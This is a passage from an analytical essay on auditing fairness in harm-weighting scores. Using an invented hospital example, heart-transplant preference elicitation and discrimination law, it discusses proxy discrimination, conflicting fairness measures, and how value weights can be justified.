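The next check is whether people with the same need have the same prospects, whichever group they belong to. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, give a formal version that applies to other systems as well:

F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

Here b is the benefit or harm a person receives, and F describes how it is spread across people. The letter d stands for whatever justifies different treatment, such as medical need, and s and s′ are any two groups that should not be treated differently. The equation must hold at every level of d.

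Ana and Ben have equal need on the full assessment, but the survival weights give her a score of 16 and him a score of 22. The check can detect a poor measure of need if the auditor has a better measure from another source. An auditor who checked the scores against prescriptions would have found nothing wrong, because each score matches the patient's prescriptions exactly.

Real patients rarely match this closely, so auditors often compare a model's average accuracy in each group. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) that this can mislead. If illness is distributed differently in two groups, even the best possible model will usually perform better for one of them. They suggest reweighting the whole population until its mix of cases matches that of the group being checked, then comparing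 performance again. If the gap disappears, the mix of cases explains it. A model that predicts badly for everyone can pass this test, so the auditor also has to check its overall quality.

### Swapping the target, the time horizon and the weights

The auditor then reruns the score with different choices, keeps the number of places fixed and records who gains or loses a place. This shows which choices determine who gets a place. The auditor needs access to the score and alternative data on every patient.

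| Patient | Prescriptions, survival weights | Prescriptions, relief weights | Assessment, survival weights | Assessment, relief weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 28 | 22 | 46 |
| Ben | 22 | 46 | 22 | 46 |
| Carla | 10 | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| Dev | 32 | 36 | 32 | 36 |

When the hospital uses prescriptions to measure pain, Ben and Dev get the two places under either set of weights. With the full assessment, the survival weights put Dev first and Carla last, while the relief weights put Carla first and Dev last. A manager who compared the weights using only the faulty prescription data could reasonably conclude that they make no difference, so an auditor needs to swap choices in combination as well as one at a time.

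The time horizon can also change the ranking. Suppose the hospital counts only harm in the next five years, and all the lost years of life fall after that. With the full assessment and the survival weights, Ana, Ben and Carla would each score 10 and Dev would score 2, so he would drop from first place to last.

In *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023) developed measures for this kind of test, including the share of selected people who would lose their place under some other model that is nearly as good. Using the data released with the study of the care-management algorithm, they found that changing the target could alter more decisions than switching between similarly accurate models of one target. A developer who retrains a model several times and gets stable results has therefore not tested how much the choice of target matters.

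*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* recommends repeating an evaluation with several stand-ins for the outcome that matters. Agreement between the results is reassuring unless the stand-ins share a fault. For example, prescriptions and referrals to pain clinics both depend on whether doctors take a patient's pain seriously.

### Changing only the trait

Another check is to change a person's recorded protected trait, keep everything else the same, and see whether the score changes. It detects direct use of the trait and requires only the ability to run the score, not data on outcomes. The hospital's score passes because its formula doesn't use sex, so changing Ana's recorded sex doesn't change her score.

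A more demanding version also changes whatever the trait affects. If Ana had the prescriptions that a man with her pain would have, her score would rise from 16 to 22. To make this change, the auditor has to know how sex affects prescribing, and the hospital could learn this only by assessing patients independently.

Auditors often test a model that reads text by swapping names and pronouns to see whether the result changes, but a change does not reveal its cause. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) considers a case in which women applicants do more public service than men. If public service predicts success but the model has no measure of it, the model may use signs of gender as a substitute, even if it learned from unbiased labels. In practice, this problem often looks the same as label bias, but adding a measure of public service would help with the first,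 whereas biased labels need correcting.

### Proxies that are associated and influential

Other inputs can still reveal a trait after it is deleted from the data. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, removed gender from census data and trained a decision tree to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The tree first split people by relationship status, whose possible values included "husband" and "wife".

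On their definition, a model uses a proxy if some step inside it is both associated with the trait and influential on the output. They measure association like this:

Association = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] ÷ H(X, Z)

X is the result of the step, Z is the trait, and H measures uncertainty, so H(X | Z) is how uncertain X remains once Z is known. The association is 1 if X and Z determine each other and 0 if they are unrelated. Influence is the probability that the output would change if the auditor replaced the step's result with that of a randomly chosen person. A model has (ε, δ)-proxy use when a step's association is at least ε and its influence is at least δ.

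Suppose a hospital marks 40 of 50 men and 10 of 50 women as having severe pain, and operates on everyone it marks. The mark's influence on the decision is 0.5, because replacing a patient's mark at random would change the decision half the time. The association between the mark and sex is only 0.16, so an auditor who set ε at 0.2 would miss the proxy, even though guessing patients' sex from the mark would be right 80 per cent of the time.

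Datta and colleagues look inside the model because a proxy may not show up in outcomes. They describe a bank that uses postcodes to favour white customers, and also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in borrowing. The share of customers who get offers no longer differs by race, but the postcode step still sorts them by race. To find that step, an auditor needs the program itself and data on customers' race. Their method worked on decision trees and similar models, and they left large neural networks to later work.

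Datta and colleagues' test cannot establish whether the hospital is treating women unfairly. Doctors may be overlooking women's pain, or 40 of the men and only 10 of the women may actually have severe pain. The association and influence are the same in both cases, because neither calculation includes how much pain the patients are in. They leave this judgment to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice people who decide which proxies are acceptable. In credit data from Japan, for example, they found that joblessness was associated with gender, but a lender might defend using it.

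### Proxies as causes

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by what would happen if someone changed the proxy. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. The auditor labels some effects of the trait as proxies. A score R does not discriminate through a proxy P if, for any two values p and p′:

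Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′))

The notation do(P = p) means setting the proxy P to p by intervention. This is not the same as observing people whose proxy is already p, since they may also differ from other people in other ways.

The definition helps explain why deleting a proxy can fail. Suppose needing an interpreter causes patients to have two fewer appointments a year than others who are equally ill, and a score counts appointments as a sign of need. If "needs an interpreter" is deleted from the inputs, these patients' appointment counts are still too low by two. The score can correct this by adding two appointments for these patients, but only if it keeps the variable that identifies them. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that leaving out the proxy is enough when the proxy has no effect on the remaining inputs.

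They also define a resolving variable, an effect of the trait that the auditor accepts as fair. Their example is a dispute over admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate because they applied to more competitive departments. Someone who accepts choice of department as a resolving variable will find no discrimination in that difference, but someone who thinks women were steered towards those departments may disagree.

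Tests that use only the data generally cannot settle such disputes. Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal graphs that produce exactly the same data, although only one contains discrimination by their definition. In the hospital's case, a difference in scores may be medically legitimate if sex affects a disease that affects pain, but it is an error if sex affects prescribing. To distinguish these explanations, the auditor has to find out how the records were produced, and may still draw the wrong causal graph.

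Even a correct graph does not determine which variables to label as proxies. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) describes this labelling as "deliberate judgment calls". The graph also does not determine a fair weight. In the example, the men stand to lose more years of life than the women, so years of life are associated with sex and influence the ranking. An auditor could establish that this difference is real and still not know whether a year of life should count for 10 points.

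### The exchange rates a score implies

The last check is to work out which harms the score treats as equal. A year of life counts as much as five years of severe pain with the survival weights, and 1.7 years with the relief weights. On the full assessment, Dev ranks above Carla whenever a year of life is worth more than three years of severe pain, so the managers can ask themselves whether they think it is.

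The score also implies an exchange rate between women's and men's pain that nobody chose. Because prescriptions capture only half of women's pain, two years of a woman's pain add as many points as one year of a man's.

If an organization does not publish its weights, an auditor can sometimes estimate them from its rankings. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *What Do Policies Value?*, start from a simple relationship:

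Value of treating someone = weight × benefit to that person

If a service puts someone who would gain 2 units ahead of someone who would gain 6, its ranking implies that it gives each unit of the first person's benefit at least three times as much weight as the second's. Without information on benefits, an auditor can't tell whether the first person ranks higher because they gain more or because the service favours them.

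Björkegren and colleagues applied their method to PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that was more likely to select indigenous households. Those households benefited much more than others, which explained their higher selection rate. The programme gave them no extra weight, and possibly less weight than other households. A group's high or low rank is therefore weak evidence of favouritism or prejudice. The researchers also calculated that a policymaker who cared only about schooling should have favoured richer households, while one who cared only about household consumption should have favoured indigenous ones.

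The method needs good estimates of how much each person benefits, ideally from a randomised trial. The full method also needs some characteristics that affect the benefit but are not in themselves a reason for the policy to favour someone. Without them, the auditor may be unable to separate weights from benefits.

### Error or value choice?

The gap between Ana and Ben comes from a measurement error. It appears with both sets of weights and disappears when the hospital measures pain properly. The same error produces the two-for-one rate between men's and women's pain, so that rate needs the same repair, even though it looks like a value judgment.

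Whether Dev or Carla ranks higher depends on a value choice, which better data revealed but more data could not settle. If women on the waiting list more often have painful conditions and men more often have fatal ones, the survival weights will lower women's ranks even when every measurement is right. The hospital would then need to justify those weights, since choosing them might be indirect discrimination.

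An auditor who reported only that the original score selected two men would have missed this distinction. Correcting the prescriptions would give Ana and Ben equal claims to one place, but whether Dev or Carla got the other would still depend on the weights.

### When fairness measures conflict

Audits often summarise their findings with a standard fairness measure, but these measures can disagree. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in each group. Equalized odds requires the same error rates in each group, both among people who need help and among people who do not. Calibration, which the care-management score passed for cost, requires people with the same score to have the same average outcome in every group.

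In this invented example, a high score means an 80 per cent chance of needing care and a low score means a 20 per cent chance, in both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high score | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Patients who need care | 50 | 32 |
| Patients in need who get a high score | 40 (80%) | 16 (50%) |
| Other patients who get a high score | 10 (20%) | 4 (6%) |

The score is perfectly calibrated, but it misses half of the patients in group B who need care, compared with a fifth in group A. To find 80 per cent of those in group B, the hospital would have to select 48 of the group's low-scoring patients, about 38 of whom do not need care. It would then be selecting 62 per cent of the group B patients who do not need care, up from 6 per cent, so the selection would still not satisfy equalized odds.

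Kilbertus and colleagues cite proofs that an imperfect predictor cannot satisfy both calibration and equalized odds when the groups have different rates of need, so more data will not remove the conflict. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) explain that each measure contains a moral assumption. The assumption behind demographic parity is that the groups are equally deserving on average, whatever their need, while the one behind equalized odds is that people with the same actual outcome are equally deserving. They also warn that forcing a model to satisfy a measure can hurt the people it was supposed to protect, for instance by giving patients a treatment they don't need that has severe side effects.

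Even a single measure can give very different results depending on which people are compared. Simson and colleagues evaluated each of their models in 28 ways, varying which people they included and how they grouped races. For 94.5 per cent of the models, the measured gap varied by at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A company could pick the most flattering result, a practice Simson and colleagues call "fairness hacking". Putting all minorities into one group was one way to hide unequal treatment. Auditors can make fairness hacking much harder by choosing the comparison in advance or publishing the results of all the comparisons.

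### Missing traits and uncertain need

Many organizations do not record race or disability, so an auditor may have to infer them. Datta and colleagues defend this by arguing that inferring a trait to prevent discrimination is different from using it in a decision. But errors in the inferred traits can hide a disparity. If two groups are the same size and the auditor misclassifies 20 per cent of each at random, a true gap of 10 points will look like 6. In small groups, a few unusual cases can also create or conceal a gap.

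People who never entered the records are harder to account for. If women with severe pain are less likely to reach the hospital at all, an auditor cannot tell from its waiting list how many are missing. Pfohl and colleagues find that both simple comparisons and their own adjusted ones can fail when the data leave people out, unless the auditor makes explicit assumptions about why they are missing.

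There may be no agreed measure of need either. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) considers some measurement bias inevitable. Also, if the specialist in the invented hospital misjudged women's pain, Ana and Ben would not have equal need.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tests a partial check for label errors concentrated in one group. It looks at where a model's predictions disagree with the labels, so it doesn't require knowing the correct labels. The check becomes less sensitive when the model learns the errors too, so its results can suggest bias but don't measure it directly. A small set of carefully checked labels can confirm the finding. The hospital could similarly give full assessments to a random sample of patients, which would cost much less than assessing everyone.

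### Does an audit disguise a political question?

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that research on fair algorithms often presents political disputes as technical ones. People disagree about how to share scarce resources, and no formula can settle how strongly to correct a disparity. He also thinks the focus on gaps between groups leaves out other injustices. For example, courts use risk scores to decide whom to detain before trial, and detaining people for crimes they have not committed might be wrong even if the scores had no racial bias.

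He is particularly critical of audits in hiring. Companies that sell screening software advertise that it has passed bias audits, but he knows of none that has let independent researchers test whether the software predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave the same applicant a much higher score after journalists digitally added a bookshelf to the background. A tool could make such mistakes equally often for men and women and still pass a bias audit.

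This is a convincing objection to audits that end in a pass mark. It has less force against an audit that reports exchange rates, because people can argue about a rate such as "one year of life for five years of pain". Björkegren and colleagues want to shift debate this way, from who should receive a benefit to which results and which people a policy should value most. Narayanan himself accepts fairness measures as diagnostic tools, though not as constraints a system must satisfy.

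Someone also has to decide which findings deserve attention. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) asked crowdworkers which cases of possible AI bias most needed review. When a comparison was repeated, they chose the same case only 52.9 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Their combined choices favoured some cases, especially those with high stakes, but for race and gender identity the choices had almost no relation to the size of the gap between groups. An auditor who lists the largest gaps first therefore sets priorities that these participants did not share.

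Narayanan also wants people to be able to get explanations of decisions about them and to appeal those decisions. A group comparison might show that the hospital underestimates women's pain on average, but Ana would still need a way to challenge her own record before the operations are allocated.

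## What can justify a harm weighting

Carla is in the most pain of the invented hospital's patients but comes last under its survival weights, so she could reasonably ask why the managers chose those weights. They might reply that the weights produce the best results, that they were chosen through a fair procedure, or that the public prefers them. Researchers who fitted weights for American heart transplants in 2026 relied on results and preferences, and their study is detailed enough for us to test all three replies.

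### Eliciting weights for heart transplants

Planners who want people's views on organ allocation usually ask which characteristics of a patient should count for more, such as blood type or distance from the donor. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare the results of whole policies instead. They argue that people should say what they want the system to achieve and let a computer find the rule that achieves it. This was one of the questions:

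| Result | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 9.7 | 10.4 |
| One-year survival of patients who get no transplant | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| Patients who get a transplant within a year | 77.1% | 75.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients from poor areas | 62.6% | 57.2% |
| Transplant rate for patients who are hard to match | 26.0% | 26.8% |
| Average distance a heart travels | 854 miles | 805 miles |

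Respondents could choose A, B or "too close to call". The screen also turned the percentages into numbers of people: Policy B would mean 692 fewer deaths a year, but 55 fewer transplants for patients from poor areas. After each answer, the program chose another question that would narrow down the respondent's weights. It needed about 40 questions per person. The model behind it is a weighted sum:

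Value of a policy = Σ (over the six results) of weight × result

The program rescales each result so that 0 is the worst end of its range and 1 is the best, and the weights add up to 1. These are the average weights of the 26 people who finished. The last column follows from the other two:

| Result | Weight | Range | Change worth one extra year of life per donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 0.37 | 5 to 22 years | 1 year |
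| One-year survival without a transplant | 0.28 | 50 to 100% | 3.9 points |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 40 to 100% | 10.9 points |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 0.09 | 20 to 80% | 14.5 points |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 0.10 | 20 to 80% | 13.1 points |
| Distance | 0.04 | 0 to 1,000 miles | 544 miles |

Policy B beats Policy A by 0.084 on these weights. Better survival on the waiting list contributes 0.077 to this margin, while the loss to patients from poor areas subtracts only 0.008.

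To check the fit, the researchers asked each person ten more questions. The person's own weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers, or 80 per cent excluding answers of "too close to call". Accuracy rises to 93.6 per cent if predictions that miss by no more than 0.1 also count as correct. That margin is generous, because someone with the average weights could have picked either policy in the question above and the prediction would have counted as correct.

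Thirteen respondents also explained their choices in writing. Language models that read these explanations predicted at most 79.2 per cent of the new answers, while the weighted sum predicted 82.3 per cent. The difference is about four answers out of 130, so it is weak evidence that the explanations contained nothing missing from the weights.

A weighted sum cannot express some views. A respondent might think that no policy should let the transplant rate for poor areas fall below half, whatever the benefit elsewhere. Under the average weights, 2.1 extra years of life per donor would make up for a fall in that rate from 60 to 30 per cent. Zilberstein and colleagues accepted this limit for a practical reason. They prove that when preferences are unrestricted, the number of questions needed to find the best policy can grow exponentially with the number of results.

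The list of results matters as much as the weights, and it contains nothing about women, older patients or disabled patients. A policy that gains years of life by passing over people with shorter life expectancies could score well, and none of the six figures would show who had lost.

### The best results

The researchers then trained an allocation policy to score as highly as possible on the average weights, and simulated it on the patients and donors of April to December 2019:

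| Result | Current rules | Maximise years of life | Elicited weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, poor areas | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard to match | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
| Distance | 610 miles | 745 miles | 731 miles |

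The new policy does better than the current rules on everything except distance. If the simulation is right, almost any plausible weights would favour it, and its makers would hardly need to defend the weights they chose. But the years of life are statistical predictions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The weights matter more when the policy is compared with one that only maximises years of life. Using the weights loses 0.11 years of life per donor and raises the transplant rate for poor areas by 5.4 points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much those transplants should count. Zilberstein and colleagues report that their policy achieves 95 per cent of the best possible value, against 66 per cent for the current rules, but they calculate that value with the same elicited weights. The figures therefore show that the policy follows the respondents' preferences, without showing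 whether those preferences are right.

Even when people agree on the measures, a better total may not justify a loss to the person who bears it. Badano (2017), in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism*, applies an argument from John Rawls. One person can sensibly accept a loss now for a larger gain later, because she gets both. When a health service adds up gains and losses across a population, the loss falls on one person and the gain goes to others. Suppose a budget can buy one patient 40 more years, or 500 patients a month each. The 500 months come to almost 42 years, so the larger group has the higher total, although none of its members has a claim nearly as strong as hers. Badano accepts that she may have to give way to another individual with a stronger claim, but objects to her giving way because many weaker claims add up to more.

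Defenders of adding up benefits and losses across people reply that everyone's well-being counts equally in the total. Badano answers that this makes the calculation impartial between interests but still treats people as parts of one large person. Under such a calculation, a patient can lose any amount, provided enough others gain a little.

Weights that favour the worst off reduce this problem, but only for people the designers count as disadvantaged. In the heart study, patients count as disadvantaged if they live in an area that scores at least 80 on an index of economic distress or are biologically hard to match. Being poor in a prosperous area gives a patient no priority, and neither does disability.

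### A fair procedure

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, thought that theories of justice were too general to settle such questions, so they turned to how organizations decide. Daniels and Sabin (2008), in *Accountability for reasonableness*, set four conditions:

- Publicity: the organization publishes its decisions and the grounds for them.
- Relevance: the decision rests on reasons that those affected can agree are relevant.
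- Revisability: people can challenge the decision, and the organization can change it in light of new evidence and arguments.
- Enforcement: someone makes sure that the organization meets the other conditions.

A decision that meets these conditions is supposed to be legitimate even to people who think it is mistaken. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to accepting a "not guilty" verdict after a fair trial while believing the defendant did it.

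These conditions are hard to meet. Facebook's severity scores did not meet the publicity condition, since outsiders learned of them from leaked documents. The British liver score was more public, but Sarah Meredith could not appeal against her score, and when a patient group objected to the five-year limit in 2015, the limit did not change.

A score could meet all four conditions and still have unfair weights. The invented hospital's managers could publish either the survival weights or the relief weights, give relevant reasons for them, hear Carla's appeal and submit to inspection. The procedure doesn't determine which set they should choose. Badano thinks the relevance condition is the weak point, because almost any consideration has some bearing on value for money. Committees end up balancing long lists of relevant factors by intuition. Nobody can fully explain an intuition, so habit and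 pressure from vested interests can decide the balance unnoticed.

Rid (2009), in *Justice and procedure*, asks whether the four conditions make decisions fair as well as legitimate, and answers "not a clear yes". Daniels and Sabin do require, independently of the procedure, that decisions not be discriminatory. This rules out the worst weights, but applying it requires a prior view of what counts as discrimination, which the people ranked lower often dispute.

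The procedure is still worth having. Oregon's critics could object to its disability weights in 1992 because the state had published them. *Contributions of decision science to ethical priority-setting in climate and health research* (2026) recommends combining explicit weights with the four conditions. This also meets part of Badano's complaint, because a committee that must publish an exchange rate is less able to justify its decisions by intuition alone, though the rate it publishes can still be a bad one.

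### What the public prefers

If the public should set the weights because it pays for health care, the weights have to come from a representative sample of the public. The heart study demonstrates how to collect such weights, but it does not measure American opinion. Its 26 respondents came from academic communities, and 14 of them had doctorates. The published table lists no Black respondents, and another 22 people started but did not finish.

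A larger and more representative sample would fix that, but not the problem of prejudice. Suppose 95 people in 100 give a minority's transplant rate a weight of 0.02, and the five who belong to the minority give it 0.50. The average is 0.044, so the minority's results get almost no weight even though the survey recorded everyone's view accurately. The averages in the heart study may hide a similar split. The weights for hard-to-match patients had a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.16. Since no weight can be negative, a few people must have given these patients a lot of weight while most gave them little.

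Because the model doesn't allow negative weights, a respondent who wanted fewer transplants for people from poor areas would get a weight of about zero, the same as someone who was indifferent. This keeps open malice out of the average but also hides it from the researchers.

Citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study and debate a question, might help where a survey does not. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, accept that members who have experienced stigma can raise points that experts miss. But they find no evidence that assemblies reliably produce better decisions, and they suspect that officials would often learn more from asking the people affected than from asking a random sample.

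Asking the public to weight harms is like choosing insurance only when the people answering could end up in any of the groups being weighted. That is roughly true of urgency and age, but a white majority that sets a low weight for harm to Black patients runs no risk of suffering from it.

### Legal justification

Discrimination law asks a narrower question than whether the weights are right. The defence to a claim of indirect discrimination differs between legal systems:

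| Law | What the organization must show |
|---|---|
| Britain, Equality Act | The rule is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim |
| EU equality directives | The aim is legitimate, and the means are appropriate and necessary |
| US employment law (Title VII) | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity |

In an American employment case, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an effective alternative with a smaller impact. British and EU courts consider alternatives when deciding whether the means were proportionate or necessary.

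British courts commonly break proportionality into four questions, which would apply to the liver score's five-year limit roughly as follows. Gaining years of life is clearly an important enough aim. It is less clear that the limit serves this aim, because it ignores most of the years that young patients would gain. A less harmful rule may be available, now that longer records exist. Finally, a judge would have to decide whether the benefit outweighs the burden on young adults, which means comparing deaths prevented with years lost. The legal test therefore requires a harm weighting of its own, although the organization has the burden of defending one.

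EU law bans indirect discrimination by race in health care, but its directive on age and disability covers only employment. A disabled patient who objects to a hospital's score may therefore have to rely on national law.

The April 2025 executive order against disparate-impact enforcement could not repeal Title VII, so American workers can still sue. Patients have less protection because the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce federal rules against disparate racial impact in federally funded programmes. That ruling left enforcement mainly to federal agencies, which are now giving it up.

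One federal rule applies directly to health care scores. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars organizations that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through "patient care decision support tools". Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that these tools include both software and paper triage flowcharts. Organizations must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure one of these traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination from their use. Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024) gives 1 May 2025 as the compliance deadline.

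A score that ranks a group lower through a proxy, without measuring the trait itself, can fall outside the duty to search, although the general ban on discrimination still applies. Enforcement is also in doubt. In spring 2025, the American College of Radiology noted that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had removed compliance resources from its website and that its intentions had become less clear. In October 2025, a federal court struck down the parts of the wider rule that concern gender identity. HHS (2026) announced in June that the rule's "core protections" remained in effect.

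The EU's AI Act instead requires some organizations to examine the harm in advance. Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they must identify the groups it is likely to affect, the specific harms it could do them, and what they will do if those harms occur. The Act originally set these duties to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Such an assessment would have required the makers of the liver score to write down how it affected young adults, but would not have determined how much weight that effect should get.

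### Thomsen's account of the wrong

The question behind the legal test is what makes indirect discrimination wrong. Thomsen argues that it is wrong because of the harm it causes, and that unequal results are not bad in themselves. He imagines a cancer test that is right for 99 per cent of majority patients and 95 per cent of minority patients. If developers cannot make the test more accurate for minority patients, they can equalise the two rates only by misdiagnosing more majority patients. Thomsen concludes that there is no moral reason to do this, because it would help nobody.

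Thomsen's account has trouble with goods in fixed supply, such as university places and donated organs. If a university admits exactly 100 students, using a different model changes who is rejected but not how many. The change seems to redistribute harm without adding any, even if most of the newly rejected applicants belong to a minority. Thomsen replies that the same rejection can hurt some people more than others. Poorer applicants may have fewer alternatives, and a pattern of rejections can stigmatise a whole group, including members who never applied.

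To use this reply, someone has to measure the difference. Suppose a new model moves ten rejections from majority applicants to minority applicants:

Change in harm = 10 × (harm of a minority rejection − harm of a majority rejection)

If a rejection harms a minority applicant by 1.5 units and a majority applicant by 1, total harm rises by 5 units and the new model discriminates. Suppose instead that the university counts harm as lost lifetime earnings, and employers pay minority graduates less, so a rejection costs a minority applicant £200,000 and a majority applicant £250,000. Total harm then falls by £500,000, and the same change looks like an improvement. Under Thomsen's account, we can identify a discriminatory harm score only by using another harm score, whose weights may be just as disputable.

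Thomsen admits that developers will often lack the information to minimise harm accurately, and thinks we can reasonably demand only their best effort. But more information would not settle the university's case, because its two calculations differ in what they count. His remedy also creates a legal difficulty, because taking account of some groups' greater vulnerability will often mean treating people differently on the basis of a protected trait, which the law restricts more tightly than indirect discrimination.

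Thomsen leaves room for other explanations of the wrong, such as disrespect. A disabled patient who objects that a low quality weight demeans her does not need to prove that it increases total harm. The federal government's objection to Oregon's list was closer to her objection than to Thomsen's.

Weights also matter less when every reasonable measure gives the same answer. The American care-management score, for example, put Black patients at a disadvantage whether researchers measured illness by diagnoses or by laboratory results. Carla and Dev are a harder case because each comes first under a defensible set of weights.
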